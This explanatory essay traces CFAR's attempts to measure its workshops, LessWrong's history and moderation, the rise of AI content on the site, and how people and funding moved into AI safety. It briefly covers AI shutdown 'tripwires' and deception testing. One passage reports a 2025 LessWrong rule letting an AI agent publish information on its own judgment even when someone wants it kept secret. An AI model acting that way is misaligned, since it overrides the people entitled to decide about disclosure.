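In 2012, CFAR chose at random which applicants to admit to its early camps, and a year later it compared 15 who got in with 17 who didn't. Those admitted showed no visible improvement in income, happiness or exercise. They did improve on two brief personality measures, emotional stability and general self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to solve problems.

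With groups this small, the trial could have missed a large benefit. If the researchers had compared only the final scores, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about one standard deviation, which is enough to move an average person past 84% of her peers. Few courses of any kind improve scores that much. The trial also had many outcome measures, and the more things researchers measure, the more will improve by luck. CFAR's staff knew all this beforehand and wanted the trial mainly to show them which questions to ask next.

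CFAR also interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and rated how well they reasoned. The ratings were unreliable and took a lot of work, so CFAR dropped them. It was slow to release the rest of the results, which annoyed at least one person who had filled in its surveys as part of a comparison group. A staff member conceded in 2015 that CFAR should have shared the results earlier.

### One year after a workshop

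CFAR's main study, Dan Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, had no control group so that the sample could be larger. Randomising would have meant finding people who wanted to attend a workshop and making them wait a year, which CFAR thought too expensive. The study surveyed 196 people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015, about a week before their workshop. About a year later, 135 of them filled in the survey again. Their average age at the start was 27.

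Keys reported effects as *d*, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the first survey. A *d* of 0.3 would take an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd. These are some of his 24 measures:

| Measure | Effect (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
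| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people find a useful new technique | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social life | 0.11 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Conversations about biases, flaws and strategy | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

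Participants' answers improved significantly on 13 of the 24 measures, when chance alone would produce about one such result. They said they found a technique that worked every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. They tried more techniques, though they didn't hear about more, and succeeded with 39% of those they tried, up from 31%. They also became more satisfied with their love lives, mostly because the share in a relationship rose from 58% to 67%.

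Keys had much less to report about reasoning. The survey tested four kinds of error, but for three of them the sample was too small to detect any bias, so the survey couldn't show whether a workshop had reduced it. The fourth test was a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes, because if she is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Among people who saw the puzzle before their workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of those who saw it afterwards. In a sample this size, that difference could easily be luck.

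### What a control group would have settled

Almost every measure relied on people's own reports. Keys trusted the two largest effects least, because CFAR teaches participants to plan for obstacles and use their emotions, so after a workshop they know which answers are considered good.

He accounted more convincingly for the 61 people who never returned the second survey. If none of them had changed, the true effects would be 69% as large as those in the table. But people who answered only after several reminders had improved nearly as much as most earlier respondents. When CFAR followed up with participants in its last two workshops until 88% had replied, the average improvement was the same as in the full sample.

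Participants might also have improved without the training. Conscientiousness rises through people's twenties, but only by about 0.03 a year, an eighth of the increase Keys found. The gap between surveys ranged from about six months to more than eighteen, because CFAR did not insist on exactly one year and later shortened the gap to six months. People who waited longer had not improved more, so steady personal growth is an unlikely explanation.

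But it doesn't rule out a rebound. Someone may sign up for a workshop because her life feels stuck, and people at a low point tend to recover whatever they do. If she recovered within six months, she would look equally improved at six months and at eighteen. Many participants booked months ahead, so some of the recovery could have come before the first survey. Keys also asked five colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a high point or a low one. On a scale from −10 to 10, their answers averaged 0.4, slightly towards a high point. All five stressed that they were guessing, so I would not put much weight on this average.

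A waiting list would have answered this question, but it would not have shown whether the lessons themselves work. Guests at a workshop also make friends, spend days away from home and talk frankly about their lives. Keys counted all of that as part of the effect, which is reasonable for someone deciding whether to go. Testing the lessons alone would require the equivalent of Dawes's professor, such as an equally friendly retreat that teaches something else.

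### CFAR's own verdict

When CFAR appealed for donations in December 2013, it said it wanted to create people with competence, accurate beliefs, and a desire to do good. Keys's survey mostly covers competence. In *Metrics and Milestones*, its plan for using a grant, CFAR promised to devise clear measures of its mission within six months of getting the money.

In practice, CFAR's staff mostly relied on judgement. One of them later wrote that decisions to keep or drop classes had depended largely on whether the staff were personally convinced, and too little on whether the classes helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside CFAR. In *Comment reply*, Salamon wrote that CFAR made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art that helps people with hard problems such as AI risk. Her best guess was that it met much the same obstacles as other self-help movements. The relaunched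 CFAR works similarly. According to *What’s going on at CFAR?*, the staff watch guests closely, adjust the workshop and watch again, and hope that a livelier community of past guests will show them the long-term effects.

### Experiments outside the movement

Academic psychologists have better evidence, but for narrower claims. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues published two experiments on single training sessions, delivered as either a computer game or a video. Each session covered three biases, such as anchoring or looking only for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. The games may have worked better because they let people practise and gave them feedback on their own mistakes. People also improved on kinds of question that the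 training hadn't covered.

Those participants knew they were answering questions about bias, which was the objection the LessWrong reader had raised in 2009. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge avoided this problem in 2019. They gave similar training to 290 graduate students, who also had to solve a business case for their course and weren't told it was connected to the training. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and students who looked only for support for their first idea would tend to choose the worse option. Some students did the training before the case and others after, depending on their timetables. Those who had already trained were 29% less likely to choose the worse option.

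This is the best evidence that people use such training when nobody reminds them to. But it covers only one classroom decision with little at stake, and timetables are a weaker safeguard than random assignment.

Forecasting comes closest to the experimental test Yudkowsky wanted, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. In a study published in 2014, Barbara Mellers and colleagues described a two-year tournament, run for the US intelligence services, in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of events in world politics. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a short course in probability, which taught them, for instance, to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. The trained forecasters were more accurate. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported that, over four years of the tournament, training of under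 an hour lowered people's Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, by 6% to 11%, for example from 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19.

Working in teams helped too, as did putting the best forecasters together. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's suspicion that reasoning well in a group is a separate skill. But these people trained in forecasting and then made forecasts, so we don't know whether they also improved in other parts of life, such as choosing better jobs or arguing less with their families.

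People may also forecast better when they can consult a language model. In a 2025 study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave some forecasters a language model, and their accuracy improved by roughly a quarter compared with people who had a weaker model that made no predictions. This gain was larger than the one from an hour of training, though the questions and scoring differed. The model improved people's answers, but they might do no better without it.

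### How large a trial would it take?

So the founders were right that people can learn to make fewer errors of particular kinds, and there is some evidence that this improvement carries over to a new task. There is very little evidence for the larger hope that training makes people more successful in life. Keys found no rise in income after a year, even when he left out students, but that is a short time for a career to change.

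If Alexander's correlation of 0.1 is right and reflects cause and effect, a course that raised x-rationality by one standard deviation would raise success by 0.1 standard deviations. A study would need about 3,100 people, half of them trained, to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, and CFAR has hosted fewer people than that in its whole history. But the effects CFAR reported were often larger. About 250 people would have been enough to check the reported improvement in work satisfaction, and CFAR had 909 alumni by the summer of 2017.

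## LessWrong as a place for reasoning and for AI

LessWrong could reach far more people than CFAR's workshops because anyone could read it for free and write for it. Yudkowsky planned for members to start from the same essays, vote on each other's writing, and support moderators who removed whatever lowered the quality of discussion.

### How the forum was meant to work

LessWrong asks newcomers to read the Sequences so that members can save time by assuming shared knowledge, as people at a mathematics conference assume that everyone there knows calculus. Members can then write that a belief should "pay rent", meaning that it should lead people to expect some observations and not others, without defending the idea again. The ideas didn't have to be new to be useful in this way. In 2014 Yudkowsky estimated that 60% of the Sequences was standard, 25% could be found elsewhere by looking hard,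 and 15% was original.

Every member could do a small part of an editor's job by voting on posts and comments. Upvotes make a post or comment more prominent, downvotes make it less so, and a writer's running total is called karma.

In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), Yudkowsky explained why he thought readers had to use the downvote. He argued that when a fool joins a good discussion and makes it slightly worse, some of the best members leave, because they have the highest standards and the best alternatives. Their departure makes the discussion worse again, so more people leave.

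He gave no numbers, but a simple example shows how one person could do this much damage. Suppose five members write posts of quality 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and each will leave if the average falls more than 2.5 points below their own level. The average is 7, so everyone stays. Then someone joins who writes posts of quality 1. The average drops to 6, and the best writer leaves. That lowers it to 5.4, and the second-best writer leaves too. The remaining four stay, with an average of 4.75.

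Yudkowsky thought moderators usually acted too late. He argued that people from universities consider censorship a grave sin, even though universities already keep most people out with fees and grades. He also suspected that an old human instinct against letting anybody become chief made people reluctant to moderate. He urged readers to downvote a comment even if they worried that they merely disagreed with it, because he bet that nine times out of ten the comment really was bad.

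That was a guess, and votes alone can't test it, because a downvote for bad reasoning looks the same as one for an unwelcome conclusion. In *Discourse Norms* (2019), a member objected that the communities they had seen fail were ruined by people downvoting anyone who disagreed with them. LessWrong had this problem too, and in 2014 its moderators banned a user for harassing others with mass downvotes. The site now lets readers vote on a comment's quality separately from whether they agree with it, but its head moderator has conceded that a voting system isn't enough to keep a forum healthy.

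### Why it declined

LessWrong peaked at about 15,000 page views a day, according to Longterm Wiki. Then, around 2013, its two best-known writers shifted their attention, Yudkowsky mainly to fan fiction and Scott Alexander to a new blog of his own. According to the EA Forum history of the site, posts declined in both quality and number, and activity in 2015 was a fraction of its earlier level.

Alexander thought Yudkowsky's departure had exposed a weakness in the idea of the site. Yudkowsky could make decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like parts of one philosophy, but when other people wrote about them, readers got a bulletin board full of subjects they didn't care about. The topics also attracted cranks, and posting on the site became embarrassing. Experienced members moved to their own blogs, Tumblr or Facebook, which left the site to newcomers and gave everyone else another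 reason to stay away. The site had a Main section for careful posts and a Discussion section for everything else. Few people felt confident enough to post in Main, and it closed in mid-2016.

Oliver Habryka, the programmer who led the relaunch, argued instead that any forum declines unless somebody has the authority, money and motivation to fix its problems, and that LessWrong had no such person. He compared the naive posts to the ideas of first-year students, who need to have bad ideas and hear why they are bad. He thought the mistake was showing those posts to everybody. Another member thought both men had overlooked the loss of people who argued for fun, some of whom left after ideologues arrived.

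Activity recovered after 2017 even though Yudkowsky did not go back to writing most of the material, which supports Habryka's view. But the new team changed the software, moderation and staffing at once, so it is hard to know which changes helped.

### What the relaunch was for

Volunteers had already tried to agree on a direction. The *Less Wrong 2016 strategy proposal* set the goal of promoting both epistemic and instrumental rationality, which is close to what Yudkowsky had asked for in 2009.

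The people who rebuilt the site had a more urgent purpose. Before the relaunch, Anna Salamon had argued that the world was in "a deadly puzzle" and needed something like a miracle of good thought to survive. She believed the movement could help, but only if its members thought together and built on each other's work. To do that, they needed to return to a single shared conversation, with writing that everyone could be assumed to have read. It would cover technical problems in AI safety and anything else that might bear on survival, including how to think. Habryka quoted her argument at length when he explained why LessWrong was worth saving.

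The project's backers also had ties to AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave $80,000 for the relaunch, and a private donor gave $10,000. The project was legally part of CFAR, which had announced its own focus on AI safety the year before. Habryka and Ben Pace worked on it full-time. The institute lent them Matthew Graves, who, according to LessWrong, provided part-time support and oversight.

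Habryka wanted to fix three problems, starting with the community's failure to preserve its ideas. He compared it to a physics profession with no journals and a single textbook about ten years old, because its best recent ideas had appeared on Facebook, where people discussed them and forgot them. The new site therefore gave its core essays a permanent place on the front page and let members collect posts into their own sequences. Good new work was supposed to join the core, and a strong enough argument could change what was already there.

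He also wanted readers to see less of the bad writing. New posts would appear only on their author's page until a moderator or a member with high karma promoted them. He gave moderators better tools, including one that could cancel all of a user's votes.

Under the new voting rules, members with more karma had more influence. At the relaunch, a vote counted for the logarithm, to base 5, of the voter's karma:

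weight = log₅(karma)

A member with 25 karma had a vote worth 2, and one with 15,625 had a vote worth 6. Voting power therefore grew much more slowly than karma. The rule helps if votes reflect good judgement, but it gives extra weight to any mistake that established members share.

Habryka was also experimenting with a scheme that gives more weight to votes from people whom trusted members trust. The definition is circular, but linear algebra can solve it, and Google used the same approach to rank web pages by the links between them. One reader warned that someone could create many fake accounts to vote for each other, and suggested that all trust should start from a few named accounts. That would defeat the fakes, but whoever chose the named accounts would be deciding whose judgement mattered.

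Another reader wanted the team to interview people outside the movement, such as psychologists, political advisers and synthetic biologists, who might be put off by its jokes and jargon. Habryka answered that online communities fail more often because they are boring than because they are weird. The reader replied that the team risked building a site for the existing social circle instead of the intellectual community it needed. The same tension between church and craft ran through Yudkowsky's 2009 essays, and the software did not resolve it.

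The new LessWrong's stated purpose was to be a place to learn and apply rationality. Ruby, who later became the site's lead administrator, said openly that the team chose among the many ways to run such a site with intellectual progress, truth, existential risk and the far future in mind.

### From a website to infrastructure

By 2021 the team's name no longer suited it. Habryka wrote in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021) that he had told a meeting that LessWrong needed to work out what the LessWrong team's top priority for LessWrong should be. His colleagues laughed, and he decided to rename the organisation.

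He had founded the team to revive the site and the intellectual culture around it, because he believed the community could affect the long-term future. Four years later he asked what was holding back a better future, and concluded that running a good website was no longer enough. The team had already written grant-making software that helped distribute more than $30 million, run a retreat for 60 to 70 people whose work it thought reduced the risk of extinction, and opened an office for organisations with similar aims. LessWrong became one of the team's several projects and had its own staff.

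LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021) gives the organization's mission as building infrastructure for people who are helping humanity's long-term future. Rationality is not part of that mission statement, although the job advertisements still offered a chance to build a "rationality and longtermism community" in the Bay Area. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a priority now. Habryka chose the light cone, which in physics contains everything that a signal from a given point could ever reach, to stand for the billions of galaxies that humanity might one day fill with flourishing life.

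### How the site described itself

LessWrong's first About page was about refining an art and didn't mention AI. An early successor, preserved in LessWrong's *Old Less Wrong About Page*, described the site as "a large, active website for people who try to think rationally". Another early version listed caution about AI research among the "odd ideas" of LessWrong users, along with transhumanism and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them).

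A version of the About page from after mid-2016 called LessWrong a community for "the study of human rationality", meaning how people can make better decisions. Existential risk appeared near the bottom, in a list of less mainstream ideas that also included universal basic income. The word "study" is weak evidence of the site's strategy, because the edit history in LessWrong's *About Less Wrong [old]* lists a member called Elo as the author of the rewrite, at a time when it was unclear who was running the site.

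After the relaunch, LessWrong had two purposes, to develop and train rationality and to apply it to real-world problems. The second could include AI but did not mention it. By June 2026 the page had a section on each purpose and a separate one on AI. It still opened with improving human reasoning and decision-making, but further down it described the team as "predominantly motivated by trying to cause powerful AI outcomes to be good".

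So the site's public account of its purpose moved closer to its founder's private reasons for starting it. A footnote in the guide for new users now states that one of Yudkowsky's "ulterior motives" in 2009 was to help people think about AI. A newcomer in 2009 had to work that out or look at his personal website. This openness is an improvement, though people who came to study reasoning also learn from it that the staff have another priority.

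### When AI filled the front page

LessWrong sorts posts under six main tags: rationality, AI, world modelling, world optimisation, community and practical advice. In 2021 none of them made up more than 30% of posts. The number of AI posts rose sharply in April 2022, and by October the front page was often almost entirely about AI. These figures come from *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), in which the site's team asked readers whether the increase was a problem. AI's share was even higher among posts with more karma, so readers were also favouring AI posts when they voted.

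The team thought several things had happened at once: Yudkowsky had published two very pessimistic posts about humanity's chances, Google and OpenAI had announced impressive new models, and new researchers from AI safety training programmes had begun writing about their work.

The number of posts on most other subjects stayed about the same. If monthly AI posts rise from 30 to 90 while posts on other subjects stay at 70, AI's share rises from 30% to 56%. But a front page has limited space, so more AI posts can still displace others there. Post counts also don't show who wrote the posts. The team most wanted essays on reasoning from people who had used it to accomplish something difficult, and those people were increasingly working on AI.

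The team worried that people interested in other subjects would leave as soon as they saw the site. It also thought that work on AI required rationality more than most subjects did, because nobody yet knew how to solve the alignment problem. It considered moving the AI posts to the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical research. It decided against this because that site was for selected work and AI was one of the reasons many people cared about LessWrong. Instead it compiled 50 essays from the Sequences, showed more old posts about reasoning, and let readers choose to see more or less of each subject. From early 2023 the default settings favoured posts on rationality and world modelling.

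One reader had almost stopped reading the AI posts because there were so many and their writers seldom explained how their ideas related to earlier work. Another, who had been on LessWrong since the beginning mainly for the AI, called the Sequences "tragically flawed", arguing that their assumptions about how brains work had aged badly once deep learning succeeded.

### Who the readers are

The surveys show little about how typical either reader was. LessWrong's survey had 1,636 respondents in 2013, about 3,000 in 2016 and 558 in 2023. The 2016 survey had the most respondents of the three even though the site was near its lowest point, so response counts are a poor guide to the number of active readers.

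People also choose whether to take part, and a bigger sample doesn't fix the bias this can cause. For example, the 2013 answers suggest that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story brought in a quarter of readers, but the true share may have been lower. If people who came through the story were twice as likely as other readers to fill in a long questionnaire, the true share was one in seven. LessWrong also introduced people to effective altruism. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, though this figure may be biased in the same way.

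Some recent newcomers still mention Harry Potter when they introduce themselves on the welcome page. Others came because an AI system recommended the site. One had asked ChatGPT where to find civilised discussions online, and another was writing a book with the help of a Meta model that suggested joining.

### Higher walls

By spring 2023, so many people were arriving at LessWrong to talk about AI that its team changed the rules. Raymond Arnold announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023) that moderators would approve newcomers' comments before anyone else saw them, and that the team expected participants to have absorbed the principles in the Sequences. Ruby argued in *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023) that the standard has to rise with the number of newcomers.

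Posts about AI faced the strictest review. Arnold suggested that someone whose first attempt fell short should read for about 16 hours, think seriously about one unanswered question for another four hours, and then write up the result. He compared the site to a university, where students learn before they contribute. Yudkowsky had used the same comparison in 2009, when he argued that academics were free to despise censorship because universities already restricted who could join.

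Arnold admitted that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism", even though much of it repeated old arguments. Rejecting criticism is most dangerous when the subject is AI. If the Sequences are wrong about how minds work, requiring everyone to learn them first will deter some of the people best placed to point this out. Moderators say they don't reject posts for disagreeing, and they publish rejected posts anonymously so that others can check. This is a safeguard, but it can't account for critics who read the rules and never submitted anything.

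LessWrong next had to deal with unwanted writing by AI. In March 2025 it barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Established members could use it if they added a lot of their own, checked every claim and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. An AI agent normally needed a human co-author. It could publish alone if it had little-known information that it had good reason to think would substantially improve humanity's prospects, even if someone wanted that information kept secret.

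In 2026 LessWrong adopted a stricter rule, which requires text that a language model has written or heavily edited to go in a labelled block. Software automatically rejects posts that seem to break the rule. LessWrong's stated reason is that writing is a kind of testimony, so a reader who asks an author why she is sure of a claim should not learn that a model wrote it and that she is unsure. Authors may still use language models for research help and light editing.

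Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected to the rule because he dictates his drafts, has a model tidy them, and then edits the result. He thought the rule as written would have required several of his popular posts to carry labels that told readers to expect rubbish. Habryka replied that the posts were fine, and that tidying a dictated draft was different from letting a model write it. Arnold, by contrast, wanted the model's text to look more like a quotation. In July, the EA Forum (2026) chose a milder policy, labelling whole posts by how much of their text a detector classifies as AI-written.

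Another critic argued that useful AI safety research should be welcome even if an AI did it and wrote it up. Defenders of the rule pointed to the quality of the posts the site was already rejecting. As AI systems do more research, the rule will keep more good work off LessWrong, but moderators don't have time to judge each paper on its merits.

### Taken over, or put to use?

People who think AI has taken over LessWrong can cite the front page, the staff's motives and the rules for newcomers. People can still discuss how to weigh evidence in medicine or history, but those discussions compete for attention with a subject that many of the most active members consider a matter of survival. The karma system then gives more prominence to whatever those members like.

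The defence of LessWrong's AI content is that an art of reasoning needs something to work on. Yudkowsky had written that the art must have a purpose other than itself, and he had expected people to improve it by working on hard problems. AI is a hard problem with very high stakes, and it would be odd for a forum to train people to think about it and then discourage them from doing so. Readers who want to see less about AI can change their settings.

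The first group is right about attention, and the second is right that Yudkowsky wanted this kind of work from the start. But we can't tell from the number of AI posts or their karma whether the methods are helping. Dated predictions would be better evidence. Someone could compare the accuracy of AI forecasts on LessWrong with that of matching forecasts made elsewhere at the same time.

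## How people, money and ideas moved into AI safety

Some of the people who discussed AI on LessWrong later worked full-time on AI safety. When the site opened in 2009, hardly anyone except the Singularity Institute would have paid them for this work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, across 119 organisations. The institute changed its plans twice as the field grew, and is now a small part of it.

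### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking him to evaluate the institute. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he agreed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

When Karnofsky (2011) asked the institute's staff to list everything they were doing, they first described an idea from its president, Michael Vassar, to assemble well-known experts to make sense of research on popular subjects such as diet. Jaan Tallinn, a donor who had co-founded Skype, told Karnofsky he would like to see work on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved abnormally. In GiveWell's (2011) transcript, Tallinn conceded that it was hard to value such tools so long before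 anybody might need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

Karnofsky set out his full case on LessWrong in May 2012. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) advised against donating to the institute and made three objections to its argument.

The first concerned the plan to develop a theory of Friendly goals before anyone built a powerful AI. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory, building an AI that followed it would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster. He quoted Wei Dai, who had devised updateless decision theory. Dai compared the problem to cryptography, where even after decades of practice, some security proofs turn out to be wrong or to use a wrong definition of security. People who switch on an all-powerful AI can't correct the proof and try again.

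Karnofsky also doubted that anyone needed to take this gamble. He called Google Maps a tool because it scores the possible routes and shows the best one, but the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because nearly all software did, and thought people could use it to design and test anything more independent. Some supporters of the institute had told him that people would build agents anyway, to beat their rivals to power. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was to stop them.

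His last objection was that the institute's picture of the future was too specific. He argued that other kinds of software might change the world so much that the institute's theory became useless, and he compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

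Karnofsky was partly right. Early language models only produced text, which is close to his idea of a tool, but developers soon let them act. By 2021, OpenAI's researchers were teaching one to browse the web. Karnofsky doubted that designers would need to write out a powerful AI's goals in advance, and in practice developers train language models and can experiment on each one before building the next. But whether an AI's goals suit people has remained a central question in the field.

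### Doubts about superior rationality

Karnofsky noticed that the institute's supporters seemed to think they were more rational than other people, and he understood that it was setting up a separate group to train others. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with little in them. But he didn't think they showed that Yudkowsky was rational, just as a series of good essays on basketball wouldn't show that their author could play. He wanted to see commercial success, prestigious awards or clear innovations. Yudkowsky himself had written that rationalists should win, and Karnofsky quoted his warning against calling anyone the winner except the agent "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility".

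Karnofsky thought the belief also did practical harm. When outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, he thought it often decided they were irrational instead of improving the arguments. He also thought it hired and listened to people who already shared its assumptions. Its core staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong and rationality training than on AI. If they justified this by saying that better reasoners would eventually support the mission, he thought they needed to test whether their own views came from better reasoning. He was also troubled by the theft of $118,803 in 2009, which was 22% of the institute's budget that year.

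Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, had read a draft of Karnofsky's essay. He generally thought its complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. In the comments, he said comprehensive changes were already under way. A reader of his longer *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* pointed out a problem most charities don't have. The institute could probably raise more money by manipulating donors, but manipulation works best on people who reason badly, and the institute was trying to make people reason better.

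### From mathematics to politics

CFAR took over the training, and the renamed institute concentrated on mathematical research. In the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded, Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps first on Facebook. One of the institute's workshops the year before had produced a theory of probability for mathematical statements, which Paul Christiano, a young researcher, was developing.

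People who followed the institute closely still disagree about what it meant to do with the mathematics. In 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, published a history of the field called *What just happened?* In the comments, Wei Dai objected that Ngo had left out the institute's plan, from around 2013, to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team. Dai could find no clear retraction of the plan until much later. Someone who worked at the institute from 2015 to 2017 had told him that it was trying to recruit people for a serious effort. By 2016 the institute was moving towards a more limited AI that would carry out one decisive task.

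Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating this. He also argued that the plan at least "failed gracefully", because its first step was to understand how agents reason, and a team that got stuck there would build nothing dangerous. If Dai is right, though, the 2000 aim of building the AI lasted for years after LessWrong opened.

By January 2024 the institute no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. But it saw "a glimmer of hope" (MIRI, 2024) in the public reaction to ChatGPT, because more people, including policymakers, were discussing extinction from AI, and the quality of the discussion had improved. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change were now the top priority, and that Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, now ran the organisation.

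Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down work worldwide on frontier AI, the most advanced systems. MIRI kept a little of its old research and started a team to study the technical side of governing AI. A staff member explained on the EA Forum that MIRI's charitable status limited what it could do in Washington. That December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research together.

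In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that made the argument directly to general readers who had never heard of the Sequences. In 2009 the plan had been to teach people to reason and wait for some of them to see the danger, but the institute now thought there was too little time for that.

### What people say led them into the field

In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on the long-term future or wanted to. Many worked on AI, others on biosecurity or on building the effective altruism community. According to its account on the EA Forum, its advisers recommended people whose careers they thought would do a great deal of good. Open Philanthropy invited 242 of them, offered each $200, and got 217 replies to a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. The advisers then gave each person's career a secret score,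 so that the answers of people they thought more promising could count for more.

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose reported that survey respondents, asked about their few largest influences, gave about 40% of the credit to organisations, 30% to particular people, 15% to writing, and 10% to groups and discussion sites. Yudkowsky's writing was among the top influences on every measure, as were the works of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. CFAR and LessWrong did as well on some measures but worse on others. Respondents also said more often that rationalist organisations and writing had affected them badly than that other influences had, though some of these organisations and writings had a large positive effect overall.

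The median respondent first encountered these ideas in 2015, aged 20. According to the EA Forum, a friend, relative or other personal contact was involved in some way in 36% of cases, but no contact had introduced more than two respondents. Of the respondents, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one.

Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey in 2023. It asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Respondents wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. These are some of the results from Asya, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, who makes grants there:

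| Influence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| ESPR, a rationality camp for teenagers | 7 | 2% |

Four of these entries, with 68 mentions between them, belong to the rationality movement: Yudkowsky, Lightcone, Alexander and the camp. Between 11% and 21% of respondents put at least one of them in their top four. The lower figure assumes that everyone who named one of the others also named Yudkowsky, and the higher figure assumes that nobody named more than one. Neither CFAR nor the institute appears in the published table, which goes down to items with five mentions.

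These numbers have serious limits. The funder chose the respondents, and 60% of them named something it was paying for, so some may have wanted to please it. People also don't know what they would have done otherwise. Someone who credits Yudkowsky's essays might have come across AI risk in a newspaper a year later. The survey also leaves out almost everyone who turned away from the field. If the essays brought in 30 people but put off 40 others who would have joined, researchers who surveyed only people in the field would hear from the 30 and conclude that the essays helped.

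The 2020 survey also leaves out everyone who joined the field later. If McAleese's estimates are right, at least 700 of the 1,100 people working in it in 2025 had arrived after 2022.

Yudkowsky expected people to see the danger of AI because they had learned to reason better. Neither survey asked whether this had happened, though that question matters most for the founding argument. A respondent who names Yudkowsky's writing may have learned to reason better from it, or may only have read there that AI was dangerous.

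### Three careers

Paul Christiano's career comes closest to the route the founders planned. He was active on LessWrong from 2010 and by 2013 was doing significant research on AI safety, including some mathematics of the kind the institute did. He then developed his own view that safety researchers should plan for AI built with ordinary machine learning, and joined OpenAI to work on it.

Ryan Kidd read LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story at school, but he began to expect advanced AI soon only after he met the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. During a physics doctorate in Queensland, he helped run an effective altruism group, and his focus moved from climate change to nuclear winter and then to AI. He joined the pilot of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and sent its organisers a document suggesting improvements. They invited him to join them, and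 he has helped lead MATS since late 2022.

Marius Hobbhahn's path into AI safety began in 2015, when someone handed him Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He studied machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety, paused his doctorate, attended MATS in early 2023, and founded Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception. MATS depended on people from the rationality movement, so the movement helped him even though it didn't recruit him.

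Asya gathered the accounts of Kidd and Hobbhahn by asking people she thought were doing valuable work, then had an AI system summarise their answers. The accounts show how people can enter the field, but not which route is common. Kidd read the essays as a teenager but changed his career only years later, after he joined a group and met people already working on the problem.

### Who pays for it

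The institute's early supporters included Tallinn, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky doubted that Thiel and Kurzweil shared its views. He had heard both speak at its conferences, and Thiel seemed to want faster innovation, while Kurzweil trusted transparency and strong institutions to keep AI safe.

Karnofsky advised against giving to the institute, but in the same essay he called existential risk a fairly promising area for donors and said he planned to investigate it. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, became the largest funder of AI safety. A job advertisement on the EA Forum put its spending on AI safety and the worst biological risks at around $1 billion in 2026. Its team for bringing people into the field gave away more than $150 million in 2025. By comparison, the institute had a budget of about half a million dollars at the time of the theft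 that worried Karnofsky.

The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was another large source of money, but it lasted less than a year. In 2022 it funded many organisations and projects connected with AI safety and the long-term future, until his exchange went bankrupt.

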